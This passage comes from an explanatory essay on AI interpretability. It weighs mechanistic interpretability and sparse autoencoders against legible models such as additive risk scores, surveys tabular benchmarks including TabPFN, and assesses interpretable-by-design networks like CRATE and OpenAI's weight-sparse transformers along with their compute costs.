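The examples were favourable. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without corrections, the substitute chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. A person could need several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The diagrams also don't explain why the model's attention moved where it did.

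### Is full understanding a realistic goal?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers are pursuing the wrong goal, because a terabyte-sized model probably has no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Minds, like the weather, are complex systems, they say, and people don't usually understand such systems by listing what each part does. They want researchers to start from the model's overall behaviour and the broad patterns in its activations. They also complain that a decade of work and investment has produced few practical results.

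Some evidence supports them. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. They identified the parts of the model involved and found a simple explanation of how several of them worked. But when they replaced the letters A to D with random ones, the explanation was only partly correct.

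In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported a disappointing test of sparse autoencoders. A simple probe on the raw activations detected prompts with harmful intent better than one that used the autoencoder's features, especially on unfamiliar prompts. The team made further work on the technique a lower priority. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the field, in which feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection.

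Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and his colleagues drew a broader conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had largely given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and now preferred to choose a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first, and measure whether a more complicated one did better. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that full understanding is still worth pursuing because it is more likely to hold up in new situations than a tool that happens to work on today's models.

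They disagree partly about what interpretability is for. A probe that catches 99% of harmful prompts is useful even if nobody knows how the model works. But it doesn't make the model legible, so even if the pragmatic approach succeeded, developers wouldn't understand their models the way they understood Deep Blue. Astral Codex Ten reports that the field is "starting to feel exciting again", with many techniques in use instead of one favourite.

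Yudkowsky and Soares support this research but guess that it is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be. They also estimate that in early 2025 it received about 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. If that is roughly right, slow progress is weak evidence that models can't be understood, because it may only reflect how few people have been paid to try.

### Does interpretability improve with compute?

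Sutton's argument implies that post hoc interpretability will fall behind the models if it depends mainly on human work. Sparse autoencoders have a better chance of keeping up because they are themselves a learning method. Templeton and colleagues found that an autoencoder's training error fell roughly as a power of the compute used to train it. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, reports similarly regular improvement, with up to 16 million features on GPT-4.

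But the remaining error still made the model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that is about 17 months of progress. Templeton and colleagues thought finding all the features in every layer of their model would take much more compute than training the model.

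Researchers can also use compute to name features. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They tested how well each explanation predicted when its neuron would be active. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. More capable models wrote better explanations, but the neurons of larger models were harder to explain. These results don't settle whether, with scale, explanations improve faster than neurons become harder to explain.

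Lower training error also doesn't mean that people understand the model better. Reading the names of 34 million features at ten seconds each would take nearly eleven years without a break, and would cover only one layer of one model from 2024. Other models will have to do most of the reading. Researchers can check some of their work by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as the feature's name suggests, but for the rest they would rely on one opaque system's description of another.

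## Interpretable and opaque models on tabular data

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, such as hospital or credit records with one person per row and one fact per column. A column such as "age" means the same thing in every row, which isn't true of the fifth word in a sentence or the top-left pixel of a photograph. So if legible models can match opaque ones anywhere, they should be able to on tables. Both models in these comparisons also learn from the same data, which separates the effect of legibility from the effect of hand-building. Most of the historical cases didn't separate the two.

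### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for legible models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that developers should use models people can follow for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, rather than use opaque models and explain them afterwards.

Her main objection is that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it would be a legible model that made the same predictions, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

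An explanation that predicts a model's output well may still give the wrong reasons for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal record correlate with race, so a simple model could use race to imitate a program that never considers it.

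She also calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim mainly concerns data whose columns already have a clear meaning. On such data, she says, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the models, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

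### A risk score that people can add up

An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each column and adds them up:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a constant, x₁ might be a person's age, and f₁ is a curve, learned from data, that gives the contribution of each age. People can plot every curve. The simplest additive models use whole-number points. Rudin reproduces this one, which predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. A program called RiskSLIM chose which facts the model uses and how many points each one gets.

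| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)). A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73%. With the same record, a 30-year-old gets 1 point and 50%, and a 45-year-old gets 0 points and 27%. A judge can see how much age matters and that the score ignores how serious the latest crime was.

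Rudin compares COMPAS with a simpler model, a list of three rules. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with only the three entries the list needs.

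This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because COMPAS is secret rather than opaque. Rudin says that experts designed it and that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid ran a better test in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), using data on 7,214 Broward County defendants. Logistic regression using only age and number of prior convictions predicted recidivism correctly 66.8% of the time. A support vector machine, which can learn much more complicated patterns, was right 65.2% of the time using seven facts about each defendant, and COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time. The legible model was at least as accurate as the other two, but all three were wrong about a third of the time, so these records may not contain enough information for a complex model to do better.

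The three-rule list came from a learning program, CORELS, which minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. It searches through possible lists, ruling out large groups at once. On the Broward data, it took less than a minute to prove that no list scored better than the one it found. So Sutton's two general methods, search and learning, can produce legible models too. But once CORELS has found the best short list, a faster computer can't improve it, whereas with more compute developers can usually train a larger neural network.

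### The Rashomon set

Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* tells of a crime through witnesses who contradict one another. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name in 2001 for a common situation in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. If L(f) is the error of a model f, and f* is the best model in some class F, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within ε of the best model's. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it probably includes a legible model. She developed the idea with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019).

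A large set of models may contain none that people can read. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives conditions under which the set must contain a simple model. If the set includes an accurate model and everything within a distance δ of it, and every complex model has a simple one within δ, then a simple model near the accurate one is also in the set.

For example, suppose an accurate model's predicted risk of death rises smoothly from 10% at age 40 to 30% at age 90. If predictions can be off by two percentage points without noticeably increasing the overall error, a simpler model with five steps, at 12%, 16%, 20%, 24% and 28%, can replace it. If they can be off by only 0.1 points, the replacement needs 100 steps.

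When outcomes are noisy, many models do about equally well. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and then no model can predict both correctly. Small samples make it even harder to choose between models. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 patients will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) examined decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that accurate models made up a larger share of the simpler classes, which suggests that a search among simple models has a reasonable chance of finding an accurate one.

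The argument explains why legible models often do well, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular task. Someone still has to show that the set is large and then find the simple model, which can take a lot of computation. A model can also be simple in the mathematical sense but hard to read, for example if it has few steps per column but thousands of columns. A developer can always make the set larger by accepting a larger ε, but that means being willing to give up more accuracy for interpretability.

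### The pneumonia study

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues tested additive models on two medical prediction tasks. The first used data from the pneumonia project in which readable rules had revealed the misleading asthma pattern. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, with 46 facts about each. The second task was to predict which of nearly 300,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

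The results below are AUC scores. For the first task, AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. One version of the additive model also included pairs of columns, such as age and a test result, and people can inspect each pair as a coloured grid.

| Model | Can people follow it? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
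|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs did slightly better than the opaque models on the first task and tied with the best of them on the second. In the original project, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The two studies may have prepared the data differently, but much of the gap between those scores seems to have come from the limits of logistic regression rather than from legibility in general.

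The additive model also learned the asthma pattern. Its asthma term lowered a patient's predicted risk, and so did its term for chronic lung disease. Doctors could see this and set the asthma term to zero without changing anything else. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not have worked, because the model could have learned the same pattern from a related column such as wheezing.

Developers can look for such patterns in an opaque model too. They could change every patient's asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and see whether the average predicted risk falls. Repeating this for all 46 columns would be easy. Rudin similarly concedes that an explanation method would also have exposed a neural network's reliance on the word "portable" on X-rays. But checking every pair of columns would take 1,035 tests, and even if a doctor found the pattern, the model would have no asthma term to correct.

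### Trees against deep networks

The random forest and boosted trees in Caruana's study are both ensembles of decision trees. A random forest averages many trees, while boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree but can't work out what a thousand trees combined will predict.

For years, tree ensembles were the main exception to the success of deep learning. Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux confirmed this in *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (2022). On 45 datasets, mostly with around 10,000 rows, tree ensembles beat deep networks even after extensive tuning. The networks did badly when many columns were irrelevant, and they tended to smooth over sudden jumps in the target. Trees also split on one column at a time, which suits tables because each column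 has its own meaning.

That finding is now out of date, because some neural networks have overtaken trees, and Grinsztajn has since joined the company that builds them. The finding was never evidence for legible models, since both kinds of model it compared were opaque. It did suggest that a method built on a modest assumption about tables could beat a more general one, at least for a while.

### Pretrained models for tables

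The best known of these networks is TabPFN, from Prior Labs, a transformer that its developers train once and then use on tables it has never seen. The training tables come from a program that makes up random causes and effects, for instance that A raises B and that A and B together determine the outcome, and generates rows that follow them. The network receives the outcomes for some rows and learns to predict the others. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), which applies TabPFN to a problem in chemistry, stresses that this training uses only synthetic tables and that the network is not updated on the user's data. A hospital, for example, can supply past patients' records and outcomes along with a new patient's record, and the network predicts the new outcome, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

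In theory, this training teaches the network to approximate a weighted average:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, m) × P(m | D)

Here D is the hospital's table, x is the new record, y is the outcome, and m runs over all the systems of cause and effect the program could have generated. Suppose there were only two, one implying a 20% risk for the new patient and the other 60%. If the hospital's data made the first three times as likely as the second, the prediction would be 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. But the network doesn't calculate the terms of this sum separately, so a doctor can't look up which causes and effects led to the 30%.

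The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the latest version, released in September, handles a million rows and has 220 million parameters, about four times as many as its predecessor. Google and others have released competing models.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, the main benchmark for comparing these methods. They examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51, and trained about 25 million models. They included the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a later version of the kind of additive model Caruana used, with tuning settings from its developers. They report results as Elo ratings, as in chess. Ratings aren't directly comparable between the two columns below, because the set of competing models changed.

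| Model | Type | 2025 rating | 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Legible | 919 | Not listed |
| EBM | Legible, if it has few enough terms | 1292 | Not listed |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 1404 |
| RealMLP | Neural network trained on each table | 1569 | 1474 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained neural network | Not yet released | 1866 |

Every model except TabPFN-3.5 was tuned, and its score came from combining several versions of it. In 2025 LightGBM led EBM by 240 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 80%. In 2026 TabPFN-3.5 led LightGBM by 462 points, or about 93%. The 2026 figures come from TabPFN's developer, and several of TabArena's creators have worked on TabPFN, but the benchmark's data and code are public.

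TabPFN's lead is less secure on the kinds of data hospitals often have. TabArena splits each table at random, so training and test rows come from the same population, but a hospital needs to predict outcomes for future patients and may want to use a model trained at other hospitals. Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks of the older kind still did best on tests with later data or new groups, and on large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tested the previous version, TabPFN-3, on medical tables. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes table, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. But XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and by 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU.

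The bitter lesson now holds for small and medium tables, but probably not yet fully for the largest ones or those where conditions change. Human knowledge still plays a part, because Prior Labs adjusts its invented tables to resemble difficult real ones, such as tables with many columns. Rogers describes something similar in language models, where developers now put their knowledge into the training data. The move from boosted trees to TabPFN replaced one opaque method with another, as the move from AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

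### How much accuracy does legibility cost?

Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so a tiny advantage can look large. Erickson and colleagues also published results for each table. The first four tasks below are measured by AUC, where higher is better, and the last three by an error, where lower is better.

| Task | EBM | LightGBM | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
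| Repayment of home-equity credit | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Serious financial distress | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Maternal health risk | 0.557 | 0.461 | 0.405 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Price of diamonds (dollars) | 612 | 519 | 510 |

On the credit tables, the additive model performs almost as well as the opaque models. The first row uses data from FICO, the credit-scoring company, which held a competition in 2018 and asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that the legible and opaque entries performed equally well. Seven years later, opaque models had improved greatly, but the gap on this data was still only 0.002.

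The last three rows show that legibility can reduce performance. An additive model predicts poorly when the effect of one column depends on several others. If two drugs each help a patient but cause harm together, adding their separate benefits gives the wrong answer. A term for the pair fixes this, but combinations of three or more columns need more terms, and a model with hundreds of them would no longer be legible.

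The pattern fits Rudin's explanation based on noise. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on future events that no record contains, whereas a wing section tested twice in a wind tunnel produces nearly the same sound level both times. Seven tables are too few to test this explanation, and they illustrate the range of results rather than the average.

The benchmark may also understate how well legible models do in practice. Erickson and colleagues left each table unchanged. Rudin objects to comparisons of this sort because an expert with a legible model can study its mistakes, add a better column and try again. For example, an engineer might combine wind speed and wing size into one quantity that an additive model could use. But this takes skilled people's time, and Sutton expects methods that rely on such work to lose out to methods that rely on compute.

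### Does the difference matter to a hospital or a lender?

A gap of 0.002 in AUC means the opaque model would correctly order about two more of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers in which one fell badly behind on payments and the other didn't. The variation between test samples was larger than that. Small improvements can still be worth money to a large lender. If better predictions prevented one extra loss of $10,000 in every 10,000 loans, a lender with a million loans would save $1 million. It would have to weigh that saving against the cost of checking a model its staff can't read and explaining refusals to customers and regulators.

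For a hospital, the asthma case is a good reason to accept a small loss of accuracy for interpretability. The additive model that learned the pattern had excellent test results because the test patients had been treated the same way as the training patients, so its AUC did not reveal the danger.

The choice is harder when the gap in performance is large, as it is for maternal health risk. The additive model gave the correct risk category a typical probability of 57%, compared with 63% for LightGBM and 67% for the best network. If the same gap appeared in a clinic, choosing the legible model could harm patients. It may not appear there, because a method that copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases reached 61%, which suggests that the dataset may contain near-duplicate records. A legible model would help a hospital investigate this, even if the hospital then used a different model.

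On current evidence, lenders and many hospitals could use additive models with little loss of accuracy, but they would have to measure that loss on their own data. These models no longer top the rankings, but competition has not made them obsolete. TabPFN-3.5's results could change this assessment, because its average lead over boosted trees is large and its developers haven't compared it with EBM.

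### Beyond tables

Stockfish's old evaluation was also an additive model, and it lost to a neural network. Chess lacks the noise that makes loans unpredictable, because every position has a definite result under perfect play. The Rashomon argument therefore gives little reason to expect a simple evaluation to be about as good as the best one.

Language is noisy, because many different words could come next in most sentences, but it has no columns with fixed meanings. Somebody would first have to turn a paragraph into meaningful facts, and programs that did this with parsers and hand-designed features performed worse than BERT and its successors. Rudin thinks developers can also build interpretability into image networks, but they would have to define what interpretability means for each kind of task.

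Planning is harder because small errors accumulate. A lender's model makes one prediction per application, so a slightly worse model gives slightly worse results. An agent that must get 100 steps right to complete a task will succeed 37% of the time if it gets each step right with probability 0.99, but only 13% of the time at 0.98. A hospital might gladly accept a risk score that is one percentage point less accurate in exchange for interpretability, but the same loss at each step would cut this agent's success rate by almost two-thirds.

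## Neural networks built to be interpretable

Additive models work well on many tabular datasets, but they can't interpret text or recognise objects in images. For tasks like these, the most direct test of premise 3 is to train a neural network under a constraint that should make it legible and compare it with an ordinary one. If transparent designs fail for the same reason hand-built ones did, the constrained network should perform worse, and the gap should grow with compute. Most constrained networks have been less accurate or needed more compute, but there is much less evidence about whether the gap grows.

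### Early attempts

The first such designs changed only the last steps of an image network. A prototype network compares parts of a picture with typical parts it learned from the training pictures, such as the head of a particular bird, and adds up the similarities. Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known one in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It identified 200 species of birds with about 80% accuracy, at most 3.5 percentage points below the same networks without prototypes. The best opaque systems of the time reached about 89%.

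A concept bottleneck network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's belly, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found that their network was about three percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one at identifying bird species, but slightly more accurate at grading arthritis from knee X-rays. A doctor who disagrees with one of the predicted concepts can correct it and see how the grade changes.

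Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, point out weaknesses in both designs. A prototype network learns its prototypes from data, so they may not match anything the user has in mind, and an explanation may need a great many of them. In a concept bottleneck, the step from concepts to species can itself be opaque. A simple weighted sum would fix that but is often unrealistic. Their own system asks a series of questions about the input until it is confident of the answer. It needed about 199 questions on average to identify the topic of a news article, more than most people could keep track of. A more basic problem with prototypes and bottlenecks is that an opaque network still decides whether the bird's belly is yellow.

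In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a language model's activation function, which determines how strongly each neuron responds, with one that lets strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. The share of neurons that people could quickly make sense of rose from about 35% to about 60%, with almost no loss of performance. But they also found signs that the change made some concepts easier to see by hiding others more deeply. If the test missed those hidden concepts, the results don't show that the model as a whole became more interpretable with little loss of performance.

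### CRATE

CRATE, short for "coding rate transformer", comes from a group led by Yi Ma at the University of California, Berkeley. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) calls it "fully white-box". Engineers arrived at the ordinary transformer mostly by trial and error. CRATE's designers instead chose a mathematical goal for the network's internal numbers and derived each layer as a step towards it. In simplified form, the goal is to maximise

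R(Z) − Rc(Z) − λ × (number of nonzero entries in Z)

Z contains the numbers that represent all the words or image patches. R estimates how many bits it would take to describe them together, so a high value keeps different patches from having the same representation. Rc estimates the same after sorting the information into a few simpler groups, and a low value means each group is compact. The last term favours representations that are mostly zeros.

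The first half of each CRATE layer reduces Rc. It resembles attention, but uses one learned matrix instead of an ordinary transformer's three. The second half sets small numbers to zero. Researchers can therefore check after every layer whether the network has moved closer to its goal. They know what each layer is supposed to do, but not what its matrices have learned or why the network called a particular photograph a dog. The trained network is not legible even though its derivation is clear, as with Sutton's five pages of code.

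The CRATE researchers also looked for legibility in the trained networks and found that the internal numbers often traced the outline of an object, although the networks had only been trained to name objects. This suggests better-organised representations, but seeing that a network has located a dog doesn't explain how it identified the breed.

The constraint lowered accuracy at first. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li et al., 2024) reports that the base-sized CRATE reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.0% for a vision transformer with the same patch size. Some of that gap had other causes. The vision transformer had first trained on a larger image dataset, and one of its main components had eight times as many parameters as CRATE's replacement. But making CRATE larger hardly helped, since the next size up reached only 71.3%.

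Yang and colleagues then widened the second half of each layer, gave it separate input and output matrices, and added a shortcut that carries information past it. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 8 percentage points in a test with large patches. With much smaller patches, the base-sized version of the new design, CRATE-α, reached 83.2% and the large version 85.1%.

Yang and colleagues say that their changes preserve CRATE's mathematical interpretability. That claim seems too strong for the second change, because the original derivation used the same matrix for both purposes. Ordinary transformers, which CRATE was meant to replace, also have wide layers and shortcut connections, so CRATE caught up partly by becoming more like them.

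Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, adapted CRATE to text and compared it with the design of GPT-2, using models of up to 12 layers. They measured legibility with the kind of automated test that OpenAI had used on the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In the best case, CRATE's neurons scored 103% higher, but a relative gain can look large when both scores are low. A score that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 has improved by 100%, though the explanation still predicts very little of the neuron's activity.

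### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron may connect to thousands of other parts, so even someone who knows what it responds to can't easily trace how the rest of the network uses it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all of these connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

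These were small models trained only to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they deleted as much of the model as they could without making its predictions too poor, and counted the connections in the circuit that remained. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

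The researchers also worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The one for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, so the model closes the text with the same kind of mark.

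A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then compares the average with a threshold. As an invented example, suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a list inside a list has two opening brackets, so the average is 0.2 and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. An ordinary list has one opening bracket, so the average is 0.1 and the model writes one closing bracket.

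Anyone who understands this method can predict how it will fail. If the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average drops to 0.05 and the model should write only one bracket. If a comment before a short, ordinary list contains an unmatched bracket, the model should write two. Gao and colleagues tested both inputs on the full sparse model, and it made both mistakes. The long list also caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting mistakes before seeing them is much better evidence of understanding than a small connection count.

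The bracket circuit is also much messier than the one for quotation marks. Its six main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. The researchers doubted that anyone could have traced it without already knowing which task to look for.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability. They think sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". One of the developers later wrote, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that they accepted the downside of having to train a new model because doing so made the circuits so clean.

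The researchers see the sparse models mainly as a way to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned simple conversions, called bridges, between the two models' internal numbers. They then changed the part of the sparse model that recorded a double quotation mark so that it indicated a single one, and used a bridge to apply the equivalent change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. If bridges work on larger models, a developer could get some of the benefit of a legible network without deploying one.

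### Independent tests of the sparse models

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with small models trained on children's stories. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, which confirmed the main result. On the third, the difference was less consistent.

Drori then found that the circuit left after pruning could misrepresent what the full model did. In one test, the model had to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name. But the two people always had different genders in the examples used for pruning, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name also worked. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were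 almost always wrong, so they must have relied on the second name.

Drori even obtained a circuit for a nonsense task that the model had never learned, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The procedure made the model do this by deleting the right parts. About 30 of the parts that remained were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with around ten for choosing "he" or "she".

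Drori blames the pruning rather than sparse training. Unlike OpenAI, he set deleted parts to zero instead of to their average value. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with averages even the choice between "he" and "she" needed about 100 parts. The 16-fold figure therefore doesn't represent a 16-fold improvement in understanding. The bracket result is better supported, because the researchers checked its predictions on the full model.

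In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero, without pruning, and noted where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They tested the rule by putting the weight back only where the rule applied, which had to undo at least 75% of the damage. Putting the weight back everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to work on text the language model had not seen when writing it.

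| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and were trained on the same stories. In this test, sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a simple description. Still, about 85% or more of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no such description. The percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, though the ranking of the four models does not. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that their rules can describe only a few neighbouring words, so they would miss a weight that responds to any mention of a person, for example.

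Ordinary models may also be easier to interpret than these comparisons suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that an ordinary model's neurons describe its calculations about as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's features do. If better methods make ordinary networks easier to trace, developers have less to gain from building sparse ones.

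### Language models with readable concepts

Guide Labs, an American start-up, has applied the concept bottleneck to language on a much larger scale with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model released in February 2026. Before writing each token, the model turns its internal state into scores for about 33,000 concepts that the company defined with help from other AI models, and about 100,000 more that the model discovered during training. A residual carries whatever the concepts miss. The model adds the contributions of the concepts and the residual to score each possible token.

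Suppose the model is about to write "court". The concept "tennis" might add 1.2 to that word's score, "law" 0.9 and the residual 0.3, for a total of 2.4. A user can turn "law" down and check whether the model still produces the word. But the user can't tell from the 1.2 why the model linked the passage to tennis. That link comes from a large transformer, which is as hard to follow as any other. Like the bird networks, Steerling makes the last step legible.

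Guide Labs says that concepts supply more than 84% of the contribution to Steerling's output, and that the model performs in the same range as models trained on two to seven times as much text. The company's chief executive has put Steerling's capability at about 90% of that of existing models. These are the company's own claims, and they don't establish how much capability is lost by making the model interpretable. That would require a comparison with an ordinary model trained with the same data and compute, whereas other developers' models differ in their training text, their tuning and much else. Steerling does show that a concept-based language model can have hundreds of times as many nonzero weights as OpenAI's sparse models.

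Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, claiming that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design" and that their interpretable language models match equivalent opaque ones. They define a model as interpretable if it uses concepts in the same sense as its user, its output depends only on those concepts, and it combines them in ways simple enough for the user to follow.

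These are sensible requirements, and the last one rules out a readable rule with a thousand conditions. But they are hard to satisfy in full for ordinary text, because someone has to supply concepts for everything that affects the next word. Barbiero and colleagues also allow for a residual, which they try to keep from interfering with the interpretable part. The claim would be impressive if removing the residual barely affected performance, but if most of the accuracy disappeared, the model would be an opaque one with a readable component attached. Nobody outside the team appears to have tested this on a large language model.

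### From extra compute to delay

Suppose an interpretable design needs k times as much compute as an ordinary one to perform equally well. Its developer can either spend k times as much today or wait until budgets have grown enough. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, a compute budget is 5^t times as large after t years, so the developer can match today's best ordinary model when

5^t = k, or t = ln k / ln 5

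For k = 10, this is 2.30 / 1.61, or about 1.4 years.

| Extra compute needed (k) | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months |
| 10 times | 1.4 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years |

On these figures, OpenAI's sparse models would be roughly three to four years behind. The delays are this short because compute has grown so fast. If growth slowed to a doubling every year, the delay for a model that needs 100 times as much compute would lengthen to 6.6 years.

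The calculation assumes that the developer of the interpretable model starts with the same budget as its rivals and increases it just as quickly. A company three years behind may struggle to raise that money. The calculation also assumes that both designs benefit equally from better algorithms and, above all, that k stays the same as models grow. The last assumption is doubtful for OpenAI's sparse models because nobody has trained one close to the size of a commercial model.

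Waiting for cheaper chips doesn't solve the problem of running costs either. If an answer from an ordinary model costs one cent, an equally good answer from a model that needs 100 times the compute costs a dollar. Cheaper chips lower both prices but don't change the ratio between them.

### Why the trend in k matters most

Suppose the error of each design falls as a power of compute, as it did for the molecule networks that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained. If the ordinary design's exponent is a and the interpretable design's is b, then

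k = k₀ × C^(a/b − 1)

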